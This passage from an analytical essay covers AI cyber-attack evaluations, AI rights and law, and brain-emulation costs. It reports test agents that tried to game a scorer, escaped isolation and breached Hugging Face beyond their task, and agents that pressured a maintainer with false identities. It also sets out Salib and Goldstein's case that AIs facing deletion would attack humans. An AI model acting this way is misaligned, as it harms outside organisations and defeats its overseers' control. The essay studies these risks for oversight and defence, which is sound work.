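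These are good reasons to guard the weights, but they don't explain who will restrain the owner. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry control what a company's own people, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with its most capable models, and that third parties judge whether each developer has made its case for safety. But Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow these recommendations on its own. Its separate commitments for itself include letting at least one outside expert review its risk reports.

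Karnofsky's main worry about the tool AI he proposed was that people could use it to take over the world. Good security for weights reduces the number of people who could do this, but it does nothing to stop those who already have access to the weights.

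## Does defence hold when the attacker is an AI?

Guarding the weights limits who can run the most capable models, but it doesn't protect the computers those models may attack. Szabo hoped to make computers so secure that an attacker's intelligence would not matter. Dai thought attackers had the advantage everywhere except in cryptography, and that an AI could also achieve its goals by persuading people or other machines. In 2012 neither man could test his view on an AI that attacked computers by itself, but such AIs existed by 2026.

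### Attacks on practice networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, builds imitation company networks called cyber ranges and has AI agents attack them. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to fully controlling it, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

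This was an easy target. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which took five months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, says that this range has stronger security and that its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

| Range | Model | Attempts that reached the goal |
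|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

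The Zero Energy results count against Szabo. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while its successors, facing the same network, succeeded every time they finished. If intelligence didn't matter, the older and newer models should have done about equally well. The newer models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

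AISI also estimated in November 2025 that the 80% time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. However, the tasks are becoming too easy to measure further gains. Only six take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

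Some people in the industry were not surprised. Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association supported by six large AI companies. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), he told a committee of the US Congress in June that the new abilities followed a trend nearly two years old. But AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The two views are compatible, because if ability doubles every few months, a test that no model can pass in spring may be easy by winter.

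Zero Energy was still less secure than it could have been. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), its software lacked the security updates issued since September, and AISI had turned off a Windows protection that didn't work well on simulated machines. No person or AI was watching for intruders. A set-up mistake also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against helping with attacks.

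Other tests are more encouraging for defenders. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical", the level it reserves for models that can, by themselves, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a commercial evaluation, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra also scored 52% on evading detection, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, though it was much better at finding and exploiting flaws. If that pattern holds, defenders who watch their networks closely have a better chance than those who rely on keeping intruders out.

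### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company with real defenders, although nobody had told them to. The agents were taking part in ExploitGym, OpenAI's test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, they were supposed to work in isolation from the internet, with some safeguards off so that OpenAI could measure their full ability.

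OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spend six days at its offices investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the trouble to tasks that faults in the test had made impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages on a shared service. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

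The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but held back because they believed the automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built that check. The agents tried to find out how the scorer worked, and some inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, might have useful material. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR gives examples of agents that joined after recognising that it was outside their task.

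Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on part of Hugging Face's working system, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, after reporting it to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected the two events the next day, and told the public on 21 July.

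OpenAI had already missed chances to prevent it. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to discover that agents were using the shared service to send messages and reach other parts of the network, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet through a different flaw.

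This is close to what Dai meant by the economics of security, since the defenders closed one hole and the attackers found another. But Hugging Face, a much smaller company than OpenAI, detected and stopped the attack. Detecting intruders quickly may matter as much as making it hard for them to get in.

OpenAI also concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment, or getting AI to pursue what its developers intend, as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. That fits Dai's other objection. Agents could leave messages using only the permissions they needed to install ordinary software, so they could recruit one another without breaking into anything. Of 30 agents that METR chose at random, nine had at some point received work, directly or indirectly, from a single coordinating agent. Dai had imagined an AI talking his robot servant into serving it. The OpenAI agents were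 already trying to pass the test, so the messages could recruit them by changing their plans more than their aims.

METR's account has limits. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though METR said it had marked any removals that mattered to its conclusions.

OpenAI's break-in was not the only one. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

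### Cheap attacks on easy targets

Most attackers don't need anything as inventive as the attack on Hugging Face. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, and 80 were serious enough to matter nationally. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: flaws in programs open to the internet, deceptive messages, misuse of valid accounts, and weaknesses in remote access.

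Since September the NCSC has also recorded break-ins by people using free AI tools that search for targets and attack them automatically. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports the centre's finding that these tools do simple things quickly, such as trying lists of weak passwords, and do not exploit new flaws.

Speed and low cost are dangerous enough. An attack is worth attempting if

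p × V > c,

where p is the chance of success, V is what the attacker gains from it and c is the cost of trying. Suppose a small company's files are worth $5,000 to a thief. An expert who charges $10,000 for a week's work will never bother with it. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price the thief breaks even if one attempt in 30 succeeds. Meserole expected the change to hit water, energy, healthcare and local government hardest, because many small operators in these fields have thin defences and were previously not worth a skilled attacker's time.

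The $168 leaves out some of a criminal's costs. The criminal also has to gain a foothold in the target's network, and either get past the developer's safeguards or use a weaker model that has none. The safeguards may not remain a barrier for long, since the NCSC expects openly published models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

The evidence here clearly favours Dai. Organisations have known for decades that they should replace weak passwords and install updates, and many still don't. Szabo's idea has also never been tested on most computers, because their owners haven't taken even ordinary precautions.

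### Finding the flaws first

A model that finds a flaw can help repair it. In a 2024 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, an AI system working by itself found and fixed a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. Meserole also cites researchers at Berkeley who used AI to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software in 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent, which found about 20.

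Developers have since set up programmes that give defenders more capable models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber help trusted security specialists find and repair flaws more quickly. Meserole gave no count of the repairs made under either programme, so his testimony doesn't show whether defenders are getting ahead.

In principle they could. In the earlier example of a program with 100 mistakes, a 95% chance of catching each one gave programmers almost no chance of catching them all. If AI raised the chance for each mistake to 99.9%, the chance of catching them all would be

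0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

The defender can also run this search first, before releasing the program. But the calculation assumes that the attacker's model can't find a kind of mistake that the defender's model misses. Every new version of the program can also add mistakes, and AI now helps people write new versions much faster.

After a flaw is found, everybody who uses the program still has to install the repair, and attackers can learn from the published repair where the flaw was. If an organisation takes R days to install it and attackers take A days to build a working attack from it, the organisation is exposed for R − A days. An organisation that takes 14 days to install repairs is safe from attackers who need 30 days. If AI lets them do it in one day, the same organisation is exposed for 13 days.

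Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports NCSC advice to deal with flaws within hours, not days, and to disconnect old systems that nobody can scan, repair or monitor effectively. That will be hard for a hospital, which can't restart its equipment whenever a repair arrives. AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but it does much less to speed up changes to machines that people are using.

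Defenders get some head start if developers give them the newest models first. The NCSC, citing AISI, estimates that openly published models are four to six months behind the best closed ones.

### Proof in place of search

Formal verification avoids the race to find flaws. Its users first write a specification, an exact statement of what a program must always or never do. The specification might require that no program can read another program's files without permission. They then prove mathematically that the code satisfies the specification for every possible input, whereas testing can try only some inputs.

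This is the closest software has come to Szabo's ideal. If the specification is right and the assumptions about the hardware hold, there is no violation for an attacker to find, however intelligent it is.

The difficulty has been the amount of labour verification takes. The best-known example is seL4, a small program that forms the core of an operating system and keeps other programs apart. Verifying its roughly 8,700 lines of C code took about 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying an operating system of 30 million lines would take about 69,000 person-years.

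AI fits this work unusually well because a small program can check the proofs, as Lean does in mathematics, so a model can fail a thousand times and waste only computing time. But people still have to decide what the specification should say, and they may have to rewrite old code before anyone can verify it. The saving from AI in 2025 and 2026 is therefore hard to judge from the number of proofs models can write. A fair measure would compare the full cost of verifying the same program with and without AI. Even a hundredfold saving would leave 690 person-years of work on the operating system above, which suggests verifying the most critical parts first.

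Verification also doesn't protect against stolen passwords. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly by using login details that its users had left exposed on the internet. Even a perfectly verified server would have accepted those details, because they were valid.

No AI is publicly known to have broken AES, the standard cipher that protects much of the world's data, so Szabo's model of good security still stands. But attackers can usually get around ciphers too. ExploitGym generated its secret answers with a standard cryptographic function, and the agents reproduced them within hours, apparently without finding any weakness in the mathematics. One agent confirmed that the real answer to its task matched the one produced with the function's default seed, or starting value, which whoever set up the test had left unchanged.

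### Working on people

In August 2026 AISI reported an incident of its own. During a cyber test with internet access, some agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. One used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the institute's new precautions, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring of tests as they run.

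Maintainers are attractive targets because they decide which changes go into a shared program. If one of them accepts a harmful change, everybody who installs the next version gets it. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding reports that OpenAI's model attempted such attacks during testing.

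The maintainer's refusal is reassuring, but an AI can ask a great many people. If each has a chance p of giving in, the chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of deceiving each of 300 maintainers, the chance of deceiving at least one is about 95%. The true chance per maintainer is unknown, and one refusal can't establish it. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments suggest that it won't be lower for an AI than for a human con artist.

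Dai was right that people are part of the system and that an attacker can change their minds. His conclusion, that fully solving security is nearly the same as solving Friendliness, is less convincing as a guide to what to do next. Many attacks that rely on deceiving people have ordinary technical remedies that don't require a theory of anyone's goals. A passkey, for example, is a secret that stays on its owner's device and works only with the genuine website, so an employee fooled by a fake site still can't give it away. A project can also require two maintainers to approve each change.

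The remaining case is one where the deceived person is authorised to act. If two maintainers sincerely believe that a harmful change is an improvement, the software will accept it, and a rule that checks only their identity and permission won't block it. Somebody then has to judge whether the change is good, and Dai thought the problem would come down to that judgement.

### How to tell who is winning

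Dai has been closer to the truth about the computers people use today. More intelligent attackers do better, and defenders leave well-known holes open. Szabo's view has held up for ciphers, and it might hold for more software if proofs become easy to produce. Three measurements would show whether that is happening.

Time to repair should run from the discovery of a flaw until most users have installed the fix, and it needs to be shorter than the time attackers take to exploit the flaw. Counts of flaws found can mislead, because if AI finds ten times as many flaws and organisations repair them no faster, the higher count looks like progress even though the backlog is growing.

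The share of critical code that people have verified is a more useful measure than the share of all code, because a proof for the few thousand lines that keep programs from interfering with each other protects far more than a proof for a card game. For defence to hold, people would have to verify critical code faster than companies add unverified code to the same systems.

The cost per intrusion is the easiest of the three to follow, because AISI already records it. The median cost of a successful run on Zero Energy fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI plans a new version with better isolation that tests attackers starting both outside and inside the network. An even more informative test would keep the network up to date, put a competent security team in charge of it, and run every new model against it. If the cost per intrusion rose each year even as the models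 improved, the defence would be winning. If the strongest model did no better than a weak one, Szabo would have been right about that network.

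## Can law govern AI whatever its values?

Hanson and Szabo both looked to law to restrain AIs whose values nobody could vouch for. The law could treat an AI as a legal party, able to own property and go to court, or it could bind only the company that makes the AI and treat the AI as the company's property. Hanson wanted robots to be legal parties, and his proposal depends on it, but existing law deals almost entirely with companies and people.

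### Why each side attacks

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) makes the most detailed case for treating AIs as legal parties. Salib and Goldstein would let capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Their aim is to protect humans, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious or deserve anything.

They have in mind an AI that plans ahead, has goals somewhat different from ours, and is strong enough that people can't be sure of controlling it but weak enough that it might lose a war. The company that owns it has good reason to replace it, since an AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 80% is worth much more than one whose goals overlap by 40%. The law lets the company delete the old AI, and the police and courts would take the company's side if the AI resisted. The AI therefore has a reason to disable the company and anyone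 likely to help it, which may mean everyone.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs, in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Human attacks include shutting the AIs down or retraining them. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
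| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for them either way, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

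The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Salib and Goldstein ordered them by assuming that war is destructive and that attacking is better than being attacked. They accept that other games are possible, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening punishment doesn't deter an AI that already expects to lose everything. A right not to be deleted works only sometimes. Suppose it leads people to treat obedient AIs better, so that the 5,000 from dominating them is split into 3,500 for humans and 1,500 for the AIs. The AIs then do better by obeying than by fighting, which would get them 1,000, and humans still do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But both can be true only if there is more than 4,000 to divide. Humans would also be tempted to revoke the right, because whatever it gives the AIs comes out of the humans' share.

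### What trade changes

A contract can leave both sides better off. But without courts, a buyer gains by taking the goods and not paying, and a seller gains by taking the money and not delivering, so strangers often don't trade at all. A court removes the temptation to cheat if it makes whoever breaks the contract pay damages.

Humans and AIs can't simply sign a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But they can sign ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI works on a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes, because the courts would still exist if either side cheated.

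Salib and Goldstein suppose that each such deal is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack is worth 5,000 but ends the game, while deals can be repeated. After 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, so an AI that expects to make at least that many does better by trading, provided that humans keep trading too.

This calculation gives a deal in the distant future as much weight as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that if the players discounted later gains, they would generally just need more deals. That is too optimistic. If each deal counts for only a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth

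3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ),

which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, trading for ever is worth 3,000, and attacking pays better however many deals there are. The formula also applies if δ is the chance that trade survives from one deal to the next. Larger deals would make the condition easier to meet, but both sides have to expect trade to last.

Fear can still start a war that neither side wants. Let V be the total value of continued trade, and x the chance that the other side is about to attack. Attacking brings 1,000x + 5,000(1 − x) on average, and trading brings V(1 − x), so trading is better only if

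x < (V − 5,000) / (V − 4,000).

A 0.1% suspicion is enough to justify an attack when V is 5,001, but it takes an 83% suspicion when V is 10,000. Peace is therefore much safer when trade is worth far more than war, and anything that reassures the other side helps.

For this reason Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. People could exploit weak AIs, so they would show good faith by giving up that chance and granting rights instead. But Salib and Goldstein also tell readers worried about acting too soon that if some AIs did something terrifying, people would unite and override the rights. This weakens the signal, because an AI that expects to lose its rights after the next scare, perhaps one caused by a different AI, has reason to put x fairly high.

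Contracts are also worth little without property. When the Portuguese Inquisition imprisoned merchants and took their assets, the merchants' creditors couldn't get their money back, and foreigners became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants. People would have a similar reason to avoid dealing with an AI whose owner can empty its account. But Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to privacy, self-improvement or unlimited copying, because any of these could upset the balance of power.

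The evidence cited for the claim that trade brings peace comes from studies of people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they may not apply to AI systems that could copy themselves or become a thousand times more capable in a decade.

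### What people would have to sell

Hanson argued that robots would respect the property of human pensioners with nothing to sell, because the robots would need the same law to deal with one another. Salib and Goldstein can't use this argument because they treat all AIs as a single player. In their model, humans are safe only while they have something to offer the AIs.

Salib and Goldstein think people might have something to offer for a long time because of comparative advantage. Their example is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant.

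An AI might hire people for the same reason. Suppose it wants to find as many prime numbers as possible but is short of computer chips. Any chip it uses to steer a maintenance robot can't be used to search for primes, so it may pay people to look after the machines even though it could do the work better. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy, so if the AI is short of energy instead, it would do better to take the power stations and let humans "starve in the dark". Whether people are worth hiring depends on what is scarce as well as on how clever the AI is.

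The podcast host Daniel Filan pressed Salib on this in an interview. Filan, in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, pointed out that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to live on. He added that a vastly more intelligent AI might find it too much trouble to explain a task to a person. Both objections fit in one line. If v is what the AI gains by having a person do the job, t the cost of explaining and checking it, and s the least that a person can live on, the job can support someone only if

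v > s + t.

Salib agreed that this might fail. If far more people wanted such work than the AIs needed, wages could fall almost to zero and people would starve. He claimed only that nobody can easily tell when trade between humans and AIs would stop being worthwhile.

His argument depends on that uncertainty. If both sides knew when trade would end, each would plan to attack just before that date, then just before the other side's attack, and so on back to the present. Filan asked how much to worry that trade would make AIs better at war and that each side would want to strike first. Salib answered that "medium worried is how worried you should be". As a hopeful example, he said that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without any serious military barrier, but buys its coffee instead. The example shows that a much stronger party can prefer trade, but American governments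 also have to consider voters and allies, and an AI might have neither. Filan then argued that both sides might foresee a war anyway, because people can improve software faster than they can improve themselves. Salib replied that a widening gap in ability does not by itself make war worthwhile, since even an AI that is better at everything may gain more from hiring people than from killing them.

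### An AI stronger than the courts

Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat humanity at almost no cost and needed nothing from it. They reply that few AIs would be that strong, because wars destroy what the winner hoped to gain. If an AI has a chance p of winning everything and the war destroys a share d of it, the AI can expect on average

p × (1 − d).

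If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of everything, each can expect to end up with 40% of the original total by fighting. A peaceful settlement would preserve the other 20%, so it could leave both sides better off than war. To keep war damaging for AIs, Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could prepare a way to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than humans.

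By the same formula, however, the terms of such a peace could heavily favor the AI. If it has a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of the total wealth, it can expect about 98% from fighting. It has no reason to settle for less, so people might keep only 2%. In a vastly richer economy, that could still pay for the comfortable retirement Hanson imagined, but the size of their share would depend on how the war was likely to go rather than on legal ownership.

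Rights might even help an AI to become that strong, since it could spend its earnings on chips, weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore make the rights conditional. AIs could not improve their own abilities without human oversight or invest in weapons or political influence, and they would have to tell regulators how they used their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI towards dominance, even if the breach had not yet harmed anyone. Once an AI owned property, fines and bans could deter it because it would have something to lose.

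That is sensible as long as people control the regulator. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AIs may come to make and enforce law as well as obey it. Instead of breaking a contract, an AI with enough influence over legislators could get the law changed, as the machines did in the story about the price of oxygen. People's property would be safe only as long as the ban on buying influence held.

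### Building obedience in

Salib and Goldstein want AIs to obey the law out of self-interest. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers should build AIs to obey the law, at least those doing high-stakes work such as government. Such an AI would be loyal to its user only within the law, and would refuse an illegal order even if nobody could ever discover the crime.

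They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". It obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for its boss. A drug dealer's henchman would obey the speed limit, for example, because being stopped with drugs in the car is worse for the boss than arriving late. Such agents would suit criminals well, since an AI henchman has no selfish reason to inform on its boss for a lighter sentence.

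O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments. A president who wants a rival murdered needs people to carry out the order, and those people may refuse. In a scenario O'Keefe and colleagues set in 2032, the president sends the order to a team of military AIs instead. Legal immunity often protects officials and the state from accountability afterwards. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore want governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law before entrusting them with state power.

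Earlier legal scholars usually imagined programmers translating a few rules into code. Language models made a broader approach possible because they can read a statute in ordinary English, search for relevant cases and consult a lawyer when the answer is unclear. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to have a "strong motivation to obey the law." They note that AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law, but an instruction is much weaker than such a motivation.

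The motivation to obey the law is itself a value, which brings back the problem Hanson hoped to avoid. Developers still have to make an AI care about one particular thing, and the AI might learn to behave lawfully only when it thinks someone is watching.

The law has an advantage over most other values as a target for training because legislators have already written much of it down and outsiders can check whether an AI obeys it.

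A commenter on O'Keefe's earlier forum series, *Law-Following AI 1*, objected that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. That is true only if it follows the preferences of people in general, because an AI that follows its user's preferences would help a criminal user break the law.

An AI could also obey every law and still do harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an act may be harmless when a person does it and damaging when AI systems do it at superhuman speed or scale. For instance, large numbers of trading agents might learn to get around rules written to stop human traders from manipulating a market. Many laws also depend on what a person intended, which is hard to establish for an AI. O'Keefe and colleagues think courts could work around this, perhaps by asking whether a human who did the same thing would probably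 have broken the law, but they leave the choice of method to further research. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on law-following AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

### Who answers for an AI today

Modern law puts duties on people rather than on animals or AIs, though premodern courts sometimes prosecuted animals. Salib and Goldstein state that AIs have neither legal rights nor legal duties, however capable they are. They don't survey the world's legal systems, but O'Keefe and colleagues also describe duties for AIs as a significant change still to be made. Under their proposal, AIs would have duties without the full rights of a legal person. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looks for existing legal categories that resemble this status, including one in Spain.

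Newer laws aimed at AI also work by changing what companies do, whatever the AI's values. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that break their duties under the EU's AI Act. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, though its governor vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024.

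AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test by OpenAI. American law already made it a crime to get into a protected computer without permission, but it had no penalty that could deter the agents. In practice, OpenAI had to answer for what they did, and its staff were the ones who could have stopped the test after the first alert.

Making companies pay for the harm their AIs do has a well-known weakness, which is that a company can't pay more than it has. If a precaution costs C and lowers the chance of a disaster by r, a company that thinks only of its own money will take it if

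C < r × (the harm or the company's wealth, whichever is smaller).

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one percentage point. It is worth $10 billion to society. But a company with $50 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution is worth only $500 million to the company, which won't take it. This is a good reason to have rules that apply before anything goes wrong rather than rely on lawsuits afterwards.

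Salib and Goldstein go further and argue that laws designed to hold people accountable will fail once AIs can operate without human oversight. Their conclusion seems premature while companies own the machines, because the law can hold owners liable even when they aren't supervising, as when a dangerous dog bites someone while its owner is asleep. The argument is much stronger for an AI that has copied itself onto computers without their owners' knowledge.

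### How Hanson and Szabo have done

Hanson's forecast has done poorly so far. He expected robots to trade on their own account under a law shared with people, but today's agents own nothing and work for whoever runs them. He was right that no single AI would quickly become more powerful than everyone else. His robots obey the law partly because each fears what the others might do to it, but many of today's agents are copies of one model, and Salib and Goldstein note that copies with the same goals may behave as a single actor. The 700 or so agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were not all pursuing one plan, but they cooperated so readily that fear of one another looks like a weak restraint.

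Szabo's preference for law over a newly invented philosophy has held up fairly well when applied to companies. Legislators could regulate AI developers without first settling what an AI should value.

Governments have passed laws that bind AI developers, but making AIs themselves parties to the law, as Hanson suggested, is still only a proposal in law reviews. There is therefore no evidence on whether his idea would offer protection. The laws that apply to companies have a short and mixed record. The threat of prosecution and lawsuits did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, and nobody knows how many other incidents it has prevented.

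A full trial of Hanson's proposal would come too late to be useful, but researchers could test parts of it on models that people can still switch off. They could give one group of agents their own accounts and an independent trustee who honours their bargains even when the developer doesn't want to, give another group nothing, and then tell both groups that the developer plans to retrain them. If the agents with enforceable bargains deceived and resisted less, and kept their side of the bargain when a breach would have gone unnoticed, Salib and Goldstein's game-theoretic argument would have some support. If both groups behaved alike, the players in that game would not be much like real AIs.

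A test closer to Hanson's claim would put agents with different goals in a simulated economy with one court, and let them become strong enough to rob a weaker group. The result would support Hanson if they left the group alone for fear of setting a precedent, and would support his critics' point about legislators if they voted for a special tax on the group.

To test law-following AI, researchers need a different experiment, in which they change a statute halfway through a task. An agent that obeys the law should change its behaviour when it reads the new text, whereas one that has only learned habits that look lawful will carry on as before. To test laws that bind companies, researchers would look for a developer that delays or alters a profitable model because a regulator requires it, and then has fewer serious incidents than similar companies outside that regulator's reach.

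## Did brain emulation keep pace?

Hanson's courts would seem less strange if the AIs using them had started out as people, which was the hope behind whole brain emulation. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation would require brain scanning, translation of the scans into software, and computing power. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that computers had since improved enormously, scanning had got as far as whole insect brains, and translation lagged behind both.

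### The maps so far

A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and the synapses between them. In 2008 the only one was for the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists have since mapped about ten worms and found that as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

The adult fruit fly followed in 2024, when the FlyWire project published a map of one female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and correcting its mistakes took 33 person-years. A map published in September 2026 covers a male fly's brain and ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) that this map contains 166,700 neurons and took ten years to make, with 44 person-years spent on corrections.

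Researchers have mapped only small pieces of mammal brains. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had checked only about 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. The project is valuable mainly because it also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse, and data on wiring and activity from the same animal are very rare. The largest human sample mapped is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a brain. People had fully checked 104 of its neurons when the map was published.

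### From 302 neurons to 86 billion

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the first worm cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100. At $100 a neuron, whole nervous systems or brains would cost:

| Animal | Neurons | Increase over the row above | Cost of a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | – | $30,000 |
| Fly | 140,000 | 460 times | $14 million |
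| Mouse | 70 million | 500 times | $7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 1,200 times | $8.6 trillion |

The mouse figure fits a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which Schons quotes in *Building Brains on a Computer*. The trust put imaging at $200–300 million and human corrections at $7–21 billion. Better AI has since reduced the need for corrections, and Zanichelli and colleagues think that correcting pieces of about a cubic millimetre now costs roughly as much as imaging them. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total would be around half a billion dollars.

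Mapping a human brain would still be far too expensive. Doing it for $1 billion would require the cost per neuron to fall 8,600-fold, from $100 to about 1.2 cents. That cost has fallen 165-fold since 1986, halving about every five years, and another 13 halvings at that rate would take nearly 70 years. AI may well speed this up, but $100 is also an optimistic starting point for human neurons, which are larger and more tangled than a zebrafish larva's. In the human sample, experts needed over three and a half hours to correct each neuron.

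### Why a map doesn't run

The simplest simulations treat a neuron as something that adds up its inputs, leaks charge, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. For neuron *i*, the rule is roughly

τ × dVᵢ/dt = V₀ − Vᵢ + W × Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t).

Vᵢ is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage, and τ sets how quickly the voltage returns to rest. Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with a minus sign if *j* inhibits *i*. sⱼ(t) measures how much *j* has fired recently, and W converts synapse counts into voltage.

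The connectome supplies the synapse counts. As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, it doesn't show how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes, or how readily each neuron fires. Modellers have to take those numbers from other experiments, fit them to recordings, or guess them.

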